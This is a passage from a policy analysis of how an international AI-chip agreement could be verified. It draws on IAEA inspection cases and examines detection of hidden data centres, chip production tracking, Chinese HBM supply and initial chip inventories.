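Nuclear inspectors have rarely found secret facilities by themselves. In three of Baker's four cases (Syria, North Korea and Iran), the IAEA's investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The IAEA's normal inspections were not the main source in any of the four, including Iraq.

Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's suspected reactor only after Israel had bombed it, leaving no working plant to inspect. Many people credit an Iranian dissident group with exposing Iran's first two secret facilities, although Baker finds the case for an earlier American tip compelling. Iran disclosed a third facility itself, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had discovered it. In North Korea, tips led inspectors to undeclared sites, but the inspectors' first inspections had already shown that the country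 had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

Four states are far too few to give a reliable rate, and the sample can't include secret facilities that nobody found. Nearly all the cases also come from states that had not accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, so they don't show how well inspectors would do with wider access. Even with that access, proving that nothing is hidden takes time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

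The cases support including a channel for tips in any chip agreement, along with a right to inspect the reported sites. Inspectors would have to check the tips, since a rival government might send a false one. In Iran, inspectors were able to test samples from three suspected sites for uranium particles, but a building emptied of its chip-making machines would offer less conclusive evidence.

### Production controls and the search for hidden computing

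Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) examines what happens to an international agreement as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Inspectors might at first need to find only sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but if better algorithms later made a violation possible with 1,000, they would have to find much smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how the signs of a site fade as sites get smaller.

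| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Inspectors have many more sites to check if they include smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre also uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses. The two conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but can't rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately hidden.

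Production controls depend less on the size of a violation than searches for data centres do. If inspectors follow every new chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, they do the same work whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 1,000. A hidden fab would become more feasible if a violation took fewer chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre using its chips, so the search for data centres would fail first.

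This argument is persuasive about the order in which the checks would fail, but it overstates how robust chip tracking is. Random checks of a chip register need about 100 times as many samples to detect 100 missing chips as to detect 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that stealing enough chips in transit would also become easier.

The argument also assumes that governments halt production at any fab inspectors can't track. That condition would fail if China stayed outside the agreement. Huawei's estimated 2026 output would be enough for 88 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and its fabs would add more every year. Inspectors would have to keep searching for data centres throughout the agreement, instead of mainly at its start.

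The supply chain may also become less concentrated than the argument assumes. Koopmanschap and Barten count only the three big HBM producers, but CXMT and XMC have begun adding to the supply. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis's forecasts, expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. In a very rough scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Negotiators who waited until then would have to bring more plants under control.

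### Chips made before monitoring began

Even perfect control of new production would not cover the chips that already exist. An agreement would also need an initial inventory, in which every member declares the chips it has on a single date. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing computing capacity to enter monitoring this way, with a search for any chips that owners don't declare.

The inventory would have to include parts as well as finished chips. If an agreement had begun in January 2025 and tracked only newly made dies and memory, it would have missed many of the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips Huawei produced that year, because they used TSMC dies and Samsung memory already in storage. The inventory should also cover chip-making machines, since a state could otherwise set some aside for a secret fab.

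Inspectors could check the declarations against past sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and the HBM suppliers, which a state would struggle to alter. This check would be weaker for Chinese chips with Chinese memory, because all the records would be in China. Inspectors would need the original production logs from SMIC and CXMT, and would still have to inspect a random sample of the declared chips.

Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them. Negotiators could offer an amnesty to anyone who declared their chips by the starting date. This would make the inventory more complete, but it would also undermine US export controls by letting smugglers' customers keep the chips they bought.

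Hidden chips become less useful as they age and fail, but as the threshold falls, the same stock can supply more sites that reach it. A million undeclared H100-equivalents, about the number that may be unaccounted for worldwide, could supply ten sites of 100,000 or a thousand sites of 1,000.

Later inspections might never correct a false initial inventory. If a state leaves 200,000 chips off its first declaration but honestly reports every later change, its accounts will balance every year because the missing chips appear in neither the opening nor the closing stock.
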